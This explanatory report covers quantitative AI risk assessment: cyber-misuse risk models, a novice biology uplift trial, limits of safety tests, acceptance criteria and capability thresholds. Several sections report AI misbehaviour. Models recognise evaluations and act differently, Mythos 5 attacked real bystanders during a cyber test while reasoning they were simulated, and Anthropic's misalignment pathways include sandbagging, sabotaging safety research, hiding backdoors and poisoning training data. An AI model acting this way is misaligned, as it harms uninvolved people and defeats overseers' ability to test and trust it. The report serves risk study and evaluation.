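The flowcharts help with placing safeguards. In the one for gradual loss of control, capable AI systems displace workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities. The hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want, so Chin puts most of the safeguards late in the pathway, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

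Some risks don't fit the format well. Chin notes that environmental damage from data centres builds up continuously, without any single event. For a war that grows out of an AI race, the "event" entry is that almost anything could start it.

Dependence on a chatbot poses a different problem because its causes can form a loop, with loneliness leading to heavy use and heavy use leading to more loneliness. An ordinary fault tree or event tree can't show this loop. An assessor who went through Chin's dimensions would at least notice it under "linearity", where Chin recommends methods designed for whole systems.

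Each flowchart follows only one scenario, as Chin acknowledges. Without numbers, a company that finds two plausible pathways to harm but can afford only one safeguard can't tell which pathway matters more.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a fully numerical method. Murray and colleagues designed it for the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess, and have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for harms such as bias or lost jobs.

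**1. Choose scenarios.** For cyberattacks, the team combined lists of attackers, targets and methods, which gave 560 possible combinations. It removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favoured attacks that had been common. It also made sure the remaining scenarios covered the main ways AI can help an attacker: making attacks better, more numerous or possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues admit that this process favours familiar attacks, but they think that is acceptable for a twelve-month forecast because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. This argument gets weaker the faster AI improves.

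**2. Break each scenario into parameters.** The parameters are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of succeeding at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The team splits a step until an expert can estimate it. But if the steps become too small, experts may each imagine a different route through them, and their combined estimates may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

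**3. Estimate the baseline.** The team uses past frequencies, case studies and incident reports to estimate every parameter for attackers who use little or no AI. An outside expert then reviews the scenario.

To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team sent one of them a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He disagreed with all three, but the team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and two of his objections were mild. When the team raised one estimate from 50% to 85%, he wrote that the figures were "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The published log also covers only the three falsified estimates, so readers can't tell how often he objected to the genuine ones.

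**4. Choose indicators.** Nobody can directly observe how much a new model will help attackers, so the team looks for measurable signs. It could have used incident reports or experiments with human participants, but chose benchmarks because they are cheap and easy to repeat on each new model, although their connection to actual harm is indirect.

**5. Estimate the uplift.** *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The team estimates it through *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting numbers from experts when data are lacking. Experts look at about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve and estimate what the parameter would be if attackers had that model.

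For every estimate, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their answers, but they don't have to agree. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried simulating experts. A language model answered as five different cybersecurity specialists, and the team averaged the results.

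**6. Combine the estimates.** The team uses a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a value for each parameter from the range an expert considered plausible, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. Each round uses only one expert's answers, to avoid combining an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of the next.

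The average can differ from the best guess. Suppose the number of attempts is at least 10, most likely 20 and at most 60. The distribution the team uses for quantities then has a mean of (10 + 4 × 20 + 60) / 6 = 25. The mean is above 20 because the number could be far higher than 20 but not far lower.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and one value per parameter. Fifty criminal groups try the same kind of attack, which has three steps. AI helps them make more attempts and do better at the second step.

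| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group a year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success at each step | 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.25 |
| Probability that all three steps succeed | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Successful attacks a year | 50 | 112.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $10 million | $22.5 million |

The *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds to the baseline, is $12.5 million a year. This estimate does not settle whether a developer may cite a small marginal risk as a reason to release a model.

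Separating the parameters shows how the two changes interact. Either the extra attempts or the improvement in the second step alone would add $5 million, raising the damage to $15 million. Together they add $12.5 million, because the groups also do better on the extra attempts. Someone who studied the two effects separately and added the results would underestimate the increase by $2.5 million.

The "without AI" column will become harder to fill in. Jackson and colleagues note that as attackers work AI into their operations in ways outsiders can't see, researchers will be able to confidently count fewer attacks as unaided. They may then have to run experiments that give a model to only some participants.

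### What the nine cyber models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six steps to nine kinds of attack. They estimated that the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine. They estimated a further significant increase for systems that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks they used. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI. All four kinds of parameter contributed to the increase, so AI seemed to raise both the number and the quality of attacks.

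They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. This is sensible because human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios. A language model simulating experts produced the estimates at scale, and one person checked them for implausible values. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends largely on the model's judgement. It also describes the AI systems of 2025, and much stronger ones exist now.

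The scenario with nine human experts shows how much that judgement matters. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, and the hardest tasks represent the most capable models. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often much lower quantities, so their estimate of the total risk was lower. They were also more certain, especially about highly capable AI.

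That certainty isn't evidence of accuracy. In an earlier test, the simulated experts gave similar answers when the team used two different benchmarks to describe the same model's abilities, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A model might share its successors' blind spots or, if it recognised the purpose of the questions, give misleading answers. Human experts have biases too, and few know both AI and the relevant field well, so assessors may have to choose between a doubtful estimate and no estimate.

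### Objections to the numbers, and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who build these models. Several members of the SaferAI team, including Malcolm Murray, co-wrote the paper by Jackson and colleagues, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts.

**Sparse data.** An insurer can check a model of flood damage against records of past floods. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the assessment is meant to prevent one. Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments on how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks, then compare them with the results. If a risk model predicted ten times more damage and actual damage didn't rise, they would have to review the model. But attackers, defenders and AI are all changing at once, so it would be hard to tell which of them caused a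 rise or fall in damage.

This objection is much weaker for ordinary products. The pharmacy can test its chatbot on thousands of questions and ask a few hundred parents whether they check the packet. Researchers have concentrated on quantifying catastrophic risks, where data are scarcest, but the same arithmetic would probably work better on everyday harms.

**Missing scenarios and rare disasters.** The nine kinds of attack don't include every possible attack, and the method assumes that attacks can succeed only by the routes in the model. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates are best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low.

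Averages can also hide rare disasters. The $200,000 average in the worked example could come from attacks that each cost about that much, or from 99 attacks that cost $100,000 each and one that costs $10.1 million. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

**Dependent steps.** Multiplying probabilities can give a badly wrong answer if the same factor affects success at several steps. Suppose half the groups are skilled and have a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of three steps, while the others have a 0.2 chance. The average for each step is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But the skilled groups have a 0.512 chance of completing all three steps and the others a 0.008 chance, so the correct overall probability is 0.26, more than twice as high.

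Murray and colleagues avoid some of this error by specifying the type of attacker and asking how probable each step is *given that the earlier ones succeeded*. In this example, the correct answer for the second step is 0.68, since most of the groups that completed the first are skilled. The method still misses other connections. For instance, more people will probably attempt attacks if they become easier, but the method treats the ease of attacks and the number of attempts separately.

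Adding every connection isn't a good solution either. Five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45, and the experts would have to guess how strong most of the connections are. Jackson and colleagues report doubts at the workshop about whether more complex models are worth building with such poor data.

**False precision.** A figure such as $22.5 million looks like a measurement even when every input was a guess. Wisakanto's bands and SaferAI's ranges both help avoid this. In a CSET brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that experts with little evidence needn't express their uncertainty as a single probability. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and any single number would hide how little you know.

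Verbal estimates can be just as misleading. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that qualitative assessments often mix facts with the assessors' preferences. When the five employees described earlier called a harm "unlikely", they may have meant that it was rare, or that they didn't think it should delay the launch. If they had given a number, a critic could at least have asked how they arrived at it.

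The 1975 nuclear study is a good precedent. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one adviser wondered at the outset, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the results, and in 1979 the US nuclear regulator rejected some of them. But anyone could examine the study's assumptions, so reviewers could challenge particular data and choices. The comparison is limited because a reactor design may stay in use for decades, while a new AI model may replace the old one before reviewers have finished.

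Comparisons may also be more reliable than the figures behind them. If the last step in the worked example had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the damage would be $4 million without AI and $9 million with it. Both totals would be 60% lower, but the second would still be 2.25 times the first. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards. Two risk models may give different figures for the yearly damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which is often all that a company needs to know. The error in the worked example cancels out only because it changes both totals by the same proportion. A mistake about how much AI helps with the second step would change the ratio.

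**Harms to rights.** Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and other violations of human rights are hard to capture even with rough scores. Part of the harm may be countable. If the pharmacy's chatbot gave wrong doses twice as often in Polish as in English, an assessor could estimate the extra overdoses. But Polish speakers would also get worse service because of their language, and there is no obvious way to put a number on that. If the pharmacy combined both effects into one total, a small improvement for its many English-speaking customers could appear to make up for the unequal treatment. The pharmacy would do better to estimate the overdoses and separately describe, in words, the unequal treatment and the pathway that leads to it.

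## What tests of a model show about harm

To estimate the overdoses, the pharmacy needs to know how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose, which it can find out by testing. Developers also use tests to make larger decisions, such as whether to release a model. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. A better score may be only weak evidence that fewer people will come to harm.

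### Capability, propensity and effect on people

Tests can measure three things. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, and a *propensity* test measures what it tends to do in given circumstances. A chatbot may be able to state the dose for a child but still give the adult dose to a parent who forgets to mention the child's age. Other studies measure the model's *effect* on people who use it. CSET lists questions for such studies, including whether access to a model makes a malicious person more likely to succeed and whether that depends on the person's expertise.

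Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions that biologists ask about each other's papers: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? Her example is a multiple-choice test. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. A high score on such a test shows that a model can choose the right option, but it is weaker evidence that the model would produce the answer unaided.

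The table applies her questions to three studies that the pharmacy could run.

| Study | What it measures | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 multiple-choice questions about children's doses | Capability | The chatbot can usually pick the right dose from a list | It will tell parents the right dose |
| 500 messages written to resemble those of parents | Propensity | It gives a wrong dose in 2% of messages like these | It gives a wrong dose to 2% of real parents |
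| 300 parents measure out a dose, half using the chatbot and half the leaflet | Effect | Parents in the study made fewer mistakes with the chatbot | Fewer children will take an overdose |

To predict harm from a propensity test, evaluators must infer how the model will behave in use from how it behaved in the test, and then infer how that behaviour will affect people.

The first inference fails if real use differs from the test. Suppose the pharmacists write the test messages themselves, in full sentences with the child's age and weight, and the chatbot gets 1% of the doses wrong. That figure is accurate for messages like theirs. But once the chatbot goes live, parents send messages like "how much of the pink one for a 4 yr old", and it gets 6% of those doses wrong.

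The second inference can fail even when the first holds. Suppose the old version of the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 4% of its answers, and 10% of parents don't check the packet. That makes four overdoses per thousand questions. A new version gives a wrong dose in 2% of its answers, but its answers sound so confident that 30% of parents don't check. There are now six overdoses per thousand questions, 50% more than before, even though the chatbot's error rate on the test has halved.

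Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of propensity rather than capability. One example is a question about the right dose of a drug. The definition also includes whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. But a grader sees only the response, so someone has to decide beforehand which responses make harm more likely. If that person is wrong about how parents, for example, act on dosing advice, the grades will be wrong too.

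### What researchers have measured so far

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to check whether an AI system follows some ethical principle. For each measure, they identified which part of the system it examines, what hazard it could reveal and what harm might follow.

About 90% of the measures concern just four principles: fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) and trust (11%). Most of them examine the model or its output. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some measures examine several parts.

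| Part of the system | Share of measures | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 57% | How strongly it associates words for a social group with a stereotype |
| Output | 43% | What share of its completions contain offensive language |
| User's interaction with the output | 25% | How often people follow the system's suggestions |
| Data | 16% | How prominently different groups appear in training images |

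The pharmacy would want the third row, because a measure of how often people follow suggestions could replace its guess about how many parents check the packet. But Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm users experienced. For instance, the share of offensive completions describes a hazard but doesn't show who read the completions or what happened to them.

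Some harms have no measures. The measures for social system harms covered only loss of information (such as decisions that nobody can explain) and damage to the environment, not political, cultural or socio-economic harm. There were also no measures for violence that technology makes easier.

Only 27% of the measures came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where a threshold should lie. Practitioners often use rules of thumb, such as the rule that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. The hiring tool described earlier, with a ratio of 0.75 for women, would break that rule. But the 80% threshold is a convention and doesn't estimate how much harm a lower ratio would do.

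The database search ended in August 2023, so it missed most tests of today's chatbots and all tests of today's agents. It probably also missed studies of patients who use chatbots, because it covered computing journals and conferences, where doctors are unlikely to publish. Even so, it is striking that no measurement in the 257 papers was traced to a harm, since many of the papers were written to help prevent harm.

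### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure a model's effect directly by giving it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this on an unusually large scale. Language models were scoring very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, which raised the worry that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. The study tested whether models with such high scores would also help them do the work in a real laboratory.

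The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, gave them all four hours of training in using language models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main result, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed a core set of three tasks.

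Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but nine successes in all were too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

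They had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, far more than actually did. Subject experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both forecasts were too high for each group and included a large benefit from AI that didn't appear, which is a reason for caution when using expert elicitation to estimate uplift.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant among all participants. At 21 of 22 intermediate stages, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves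 less weight than the result they had registered in advance.

The gap between the written tests and the laboratory results has at least two possible explanations. First, experts write the test questions and know the right terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Second, the participants may have used the models badly. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. Those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

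At the end of 2026, a developer can conclude from the trial that the models of mid-2025 probably didn't make novices several times more successful at tasks like these, but the trial was too small to show that those models gave no help. The developer can conclude very little about current models, which are far more capable, and finding out whether they give substantial help would require another trial. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people are getting better at using AI and partly because others will build tools on top of the models.

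Even a trial like this leaves part of the second inference open. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate, harmless tasks. Someone who meant harm would have to do much more, but might also have more than eight weeks.

Trials are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while this one was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A developer that wants to launch next month will have to use quicker tests and make a larger inference from them.

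### Weak elicitation and small changes of wording

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by trying different prompts, giving it tools or letting it make several attempts. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A tester who tries once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and may then report that it can't do the task. A tester who tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8^10), if the attempts are independent. To rule out a dangerous ability, testers therefore have to work about as hard as the most determined person who might misuse the model, and with similar tools. Many older tests fall short of this. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators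 used to prompt models as if they were chatbots answering a user's question. Such a test can miss much of what a model does when it can run programs and work on a task for hours.

Testing the pharmacy's chatbot presents the opposite problem. If an engineer spends a week perfecting the prompts, the chatbot will look more accurate in tests than it will be for a tired parent who types six words. To test for everyday harms, testers should write the way users write, even if the model then does worse.

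Small changes in wording can also affect a result, as they did when researchers rephrased the claims they gave to LITMUS, the IBM system that drafts risk cards. A team that tries only one wording can't tell how much its result depends on that wording. The pharmacy could write each test message in five ways and report the error rate for each version. If the rates ranged from 1% to 6%, the range would be more informative than the average, particularly if the 6% came from messages by people whose first language isn't English.

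### When a model recognises a test

Models, like people, sometimes behave differently when they know they are being watched. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, describes two ways this can spoil a safety test. A model that recognises a test may try to pass it and so look safer than it is, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake, and so look more dangerous.

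Models now very often recognize that they may be being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

Such a high figure is a problem because a low overall rate of carelessness can conceal a much higher rate in the tests a model doesn't suspect. Suppose a model acts carelessly in 2% of all tests, and only in those where it suspects nothing. If it suspects half of the tests, its rate of carelessness in the other half is 2 in 50, or 4%. If it suspects 96% of them, the rate in the remainder is 2 in 4, or 50%. This is a worst case, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. We can't tell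 from the 96% figure alone whether suspicion changed the model's behavior.

Critics want developers to find out which is true. A writer on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined what Anthropic had published about Mythos 5.2. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, it found such signs and could connect them to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell in which direction to adjust the company's other results. (The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and count different things, so they don't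 contradict each other.)

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

OpenAI has tried to measure the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use. The decisions came from long tasks in which an AI agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one might expect.

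When the researchers then told the models that the task was a test, the results did not change significantly. Telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose. So whether a model recognises a test may matter less than what it infers the testers want.

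This result is reassuring up to a point, because it suggests that some safety tests make agents look worse than they are. But deciding which real situations are "comparable" to a test takes judgement, and testers often choose difficult cases on purpose. The result also applies to only one kind of task. Tests of whether a model would deceive its developer might well make the model look safer than it is, and there may be few real cases to compare them with.

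It is dangerous to dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model believed that nothing was real, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

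### Designing, running and reporting a test

Anthropic divides its advice into designing, running and reporting a test. It begins with design because a safety claim can be only as sound as the test behind it. Anthropic wants a test to show whether the model did the right thing given a specific input, so somebody has to write down what the right thing is.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a grant programme, is more specific. It asks researchers to state precisely what they are measuring and what counts as a pass or a fail, explain why it matters, cite the evidence, and acknowledge gaps in it. They should also count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. If a pharmacy counted only wrong doses, a chatbot that refused to discuss doses at all could get a perfect score, even though parents would then have to guess the dose or ask a chatbot with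 fewer safeguards.

For the pharmacy, a usable definition might be: "The answer fails if it states a dose above the maximum on the leaflet for the child's age, or if it gives no dose when the leaflet has one and the parent has given the age." Two graders applying this definition would seldom disagree, and would do so much less often than if they were judging whether an answer was "unsafe".

The pharmacy should test the product that customers will use, with its system prompt, search tool and filters, because the model alone may behave differently. It should also keep some of the questions secret. Anthropic points out that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game, and a supplier that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them without making it better at answering others. To check the first inference, the pharmacy could compare its test messages with real ones after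 a trial launch and repeat the test if they differ.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, advises evaluators to report enough information for others to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. For the pharmacy, this would mean reporting the model version, the settings, the source and number of the questions, the definition of a failure, who graded the answers and how often the graders disagreed. The number of questions limits how precise the error rate can be.

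Batalis's second question is a good check on the report's first sentence. "The chatbot is safe for parents" is a much broader claim than a test of 500 messages can support. The test does support "The chatbot gave a dose above the leaflet's maximum in reply to 10 of 500 messages written by parents." A reader who knows how many parents check the packet can use that result to estimate how often a child would be given too much.

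### How far safety benchmarks are standardised

In 2024, almost no two developers reported the same safety tests. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford University project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues cited a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. They also looked for published results for 24 models on five well-known benchmarks. They found none for 13 of the models, and no model had results on all five.

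They responded by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models and publishing the results. The largest benchmark had 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias, and the smallest had 100 prompts that any model should refuse. Another mixed safe and unsafe prompts to detect models that refuse too much. A language model graded the answers on four of the five. Together the benchmarks covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

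Anyone could now compare the 24 models on the same questions, which was an improvement. But the comparison covered only their answers, so judging harm still required both inferences. Sycophancy was also not one of the six categories, so the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have had excellent scores on all five benchmarks.

Two years later, the big developers still choose most of their own safety tests. Anthropic's figure of 43% depends on its own ten-point scale and its own tools for reading a model's internal activity, so no competitor has a comparable figure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's own fixed tests for risks it already knows about. It combines these with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who look for faults.

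Developers and governments have made more progress on how to test than on which tests to use. OpenAI intends its playbook for outside evaluators to inform emerging standards, and the Canadian post is part of a series on good practice by an international network of government bodies, with contributions from the EU, France and Singapore. If companies followed such advice, a hospital could at least see how each supplier arrived at its score. The hospital would still have to ask both models the same questions itself to compare two suppliers directly.

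## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and having the decision checked

A hospital that tests two chatbots on the same questions can learn which one makes fewer mistakes, but not whether that one is good enough to use. To decide that, it needs an *acceptance criterion*, a limit on how much risk it will tolerate. It should set the limit before it sees the results, because people who have spent a year on a product can find reasons to accept almost any error rate.

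### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The maker of a large passenger aircraft has to show American and European regulators that each kind of system failure that could bring the aircraft down will occur less than about once in a billion flight-hours. The regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with system failures causing roughly a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 such possible failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

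Britain's nuclear regulator says that the risk of dying in an accident at a nuclear plant should be at most 1 in 10,000 a year for someone who lives nearby. Below 1 in a million a year, its inspectors need not press for improvements. Between those two figures, they expect the operator to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An English court held in 1949, in a case about a miner's death, that this phrase means an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the regulator's two figures are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

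The pharmacy could copy this arrangement. It estimated that out of 100,000 questions a year, 60 would lead to a child getting an adult dose for several days. Suppose it had decided beforehand never to accept more than 20 such cases a year, and to stop looking for improvements below one. It then couldn't launch the chatbot as it stands. Displaying the leaflet's dosing table beside every answer costs almost nothing and reduces the estimate to 12. Having a pharmacist also check every answer about doses would reduce it to 3, but cost £200,000 a year, or about £22,000 for each case prevented. To justify leaving out the pharmacist's check, the pharmacy would have to argue that £22,000 is grossly disproportionate to a few days in hospital and a small chance of liver failure. People will disagree about that, but they will know which comparison they are disputing.

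A developer of a general-purpose model can't derive a limit the way the aviation regulators did, because nobody has a comparable record of serious harm per conversation or an agreed list of the ways a conversation can go wrong. It also isn't obvious which unit to use. A rate that sounds very safe, such as one serious harm per million conversations, would have meant 500 serious harms a week in early 2025 if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had had one conversation a week.

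The criterion also has to cover uncertain estimates. Suppose a developer expects between 10 and 60 extra hospital admissions per million users and its limit is 40. It could launch because the middle of the range, 35, is below the limit, or wait because the top is above it. The EU code's safety margin is a reason to use the top, but each provider decides how wide the margin should be.

### Capability thresholds

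AI developers have mostly set limits on what a model can do. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's approach to chemical and biological weapons, describes one capability threshold. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them.

Developers have good reasons to work this way. They can test a model's abilities before release, but to estimate the harm, they would also have to forecast how many people want such a weapon and how far those people would get. A threshold can also work as a promise. If a company has said in advance which safeguards it will add once a model can do a certain thing, it is harder for the company to argue against adding them when the launch date is close.

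But ability is only one part of risk. According to the same summary, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed the threshold, yet the company considers the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Both can be true because Anthropic had added filters and other safeguards, which change what people can get from a model without changing what it can do. Safeguards can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic itself disclosed. The models' abilities were the same with the filters on or off, so checking them against the threshold would not have revealed the extra risk.

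A threshold also misses harms that don't require much ability. A sycophantic chatbot can harm many people because hundreds of millions use it, even if it's no better at flattery than its predecessor. For a harm like this, a developer could set a limit on what the model tends to do. If OpenAI had set a maximum sycophancy score before its April 2025 update, a score above it could have stopped the launch without an estimate of how many people the update would harm. But to justify a launch, the company would also have needed some idea of how a model scoring below the limit would affect users.

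Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic reworded two of them in 2026, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new wording on biological weapons is narrower, because the only test is whether a model could replace scarce human experts. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to avoid applying it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds don't cover. He would let companies relax a rule when they have good evidence, but thinks they should need much better evidence than they do now, especially when they are waiting to release a model.

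Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, from the same set of summaries. This is closer to how other industries work, but it is harder to check, because an outsider can more easily tell whether a model passed a particular test than whether a company judged sensibly.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

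A limit can apply to the whole risk or only to the marginal risk, the part that a new model adds to a baseline. The choice of baseline can affect the marginal risk more than the model does. In the earlier example of a cyberattack, criminals with a new model caused $22.5 million of damage a year. The table compares this with four baselines. Apart from those in the first row, the figures are newly invented.

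| Baseline | Yearly damage without the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have no AI | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| They use models that anyone can download | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| They use the developer's previous model | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| They use a competitor's best model | $22 million | $0.5 million |

A developer that wants to release the model will prefer the last row. A competitor can then cite that model to justify its own next release. Each company may be right that its release adds little damage, even if the damage would be far lower had neither gone ahead. Small increases can also add up. If each release increases the damage by 8%, ten releases raise it from $10 million to $21.6 million, though none adds more than $1.6 million.

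Defenders of marginal risk can reply that holding back a model prevents only the harm that this model would have added. If people can get an equally capable model elsewhere, holding this one back protects nobody, and some users may move to a product with weaker safeguards. The same reasoning applies to everyday harms. If parents make four dosing mistakes per thousand with the leaflet and three with the chatbot, withdrawing the chatbot would lead to more mistakes, even if three per thousand seems too many.

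I find no flaw in this as an argument about one company's decision on one release, as long as the other model really is available and equivalent.

This argument is much weaker for a regulator, who can hold back all the competitors at once. It also doesn't justify a baseline that rises with every release. An assessor could fix the baseline at one date, say January 2024, and report the total increase in risk since then next to the increase from the new model. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic now reports both absolute and marginal risk.

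### From threat to verdict in Anthropic's Risk Report

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Its writer divides a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can say exactly which step fails. Anthropic built much of its August 2026 Risk Report this way. The 186-page report describes the company's models as of 15 July and covers three threats: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment is the most formal.

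The threat is that a model with access to powerful tools inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might falsify the results of safety research. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes and counts a model's reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company has set for the model.

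Anthropic then names eight pathways. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, groups them in pairs, as the table below shows.

| Target | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Quietly making less effort than the model could; sabotaging particular projects |
| Future models | Hiding backdoors in code; poisoning training data |
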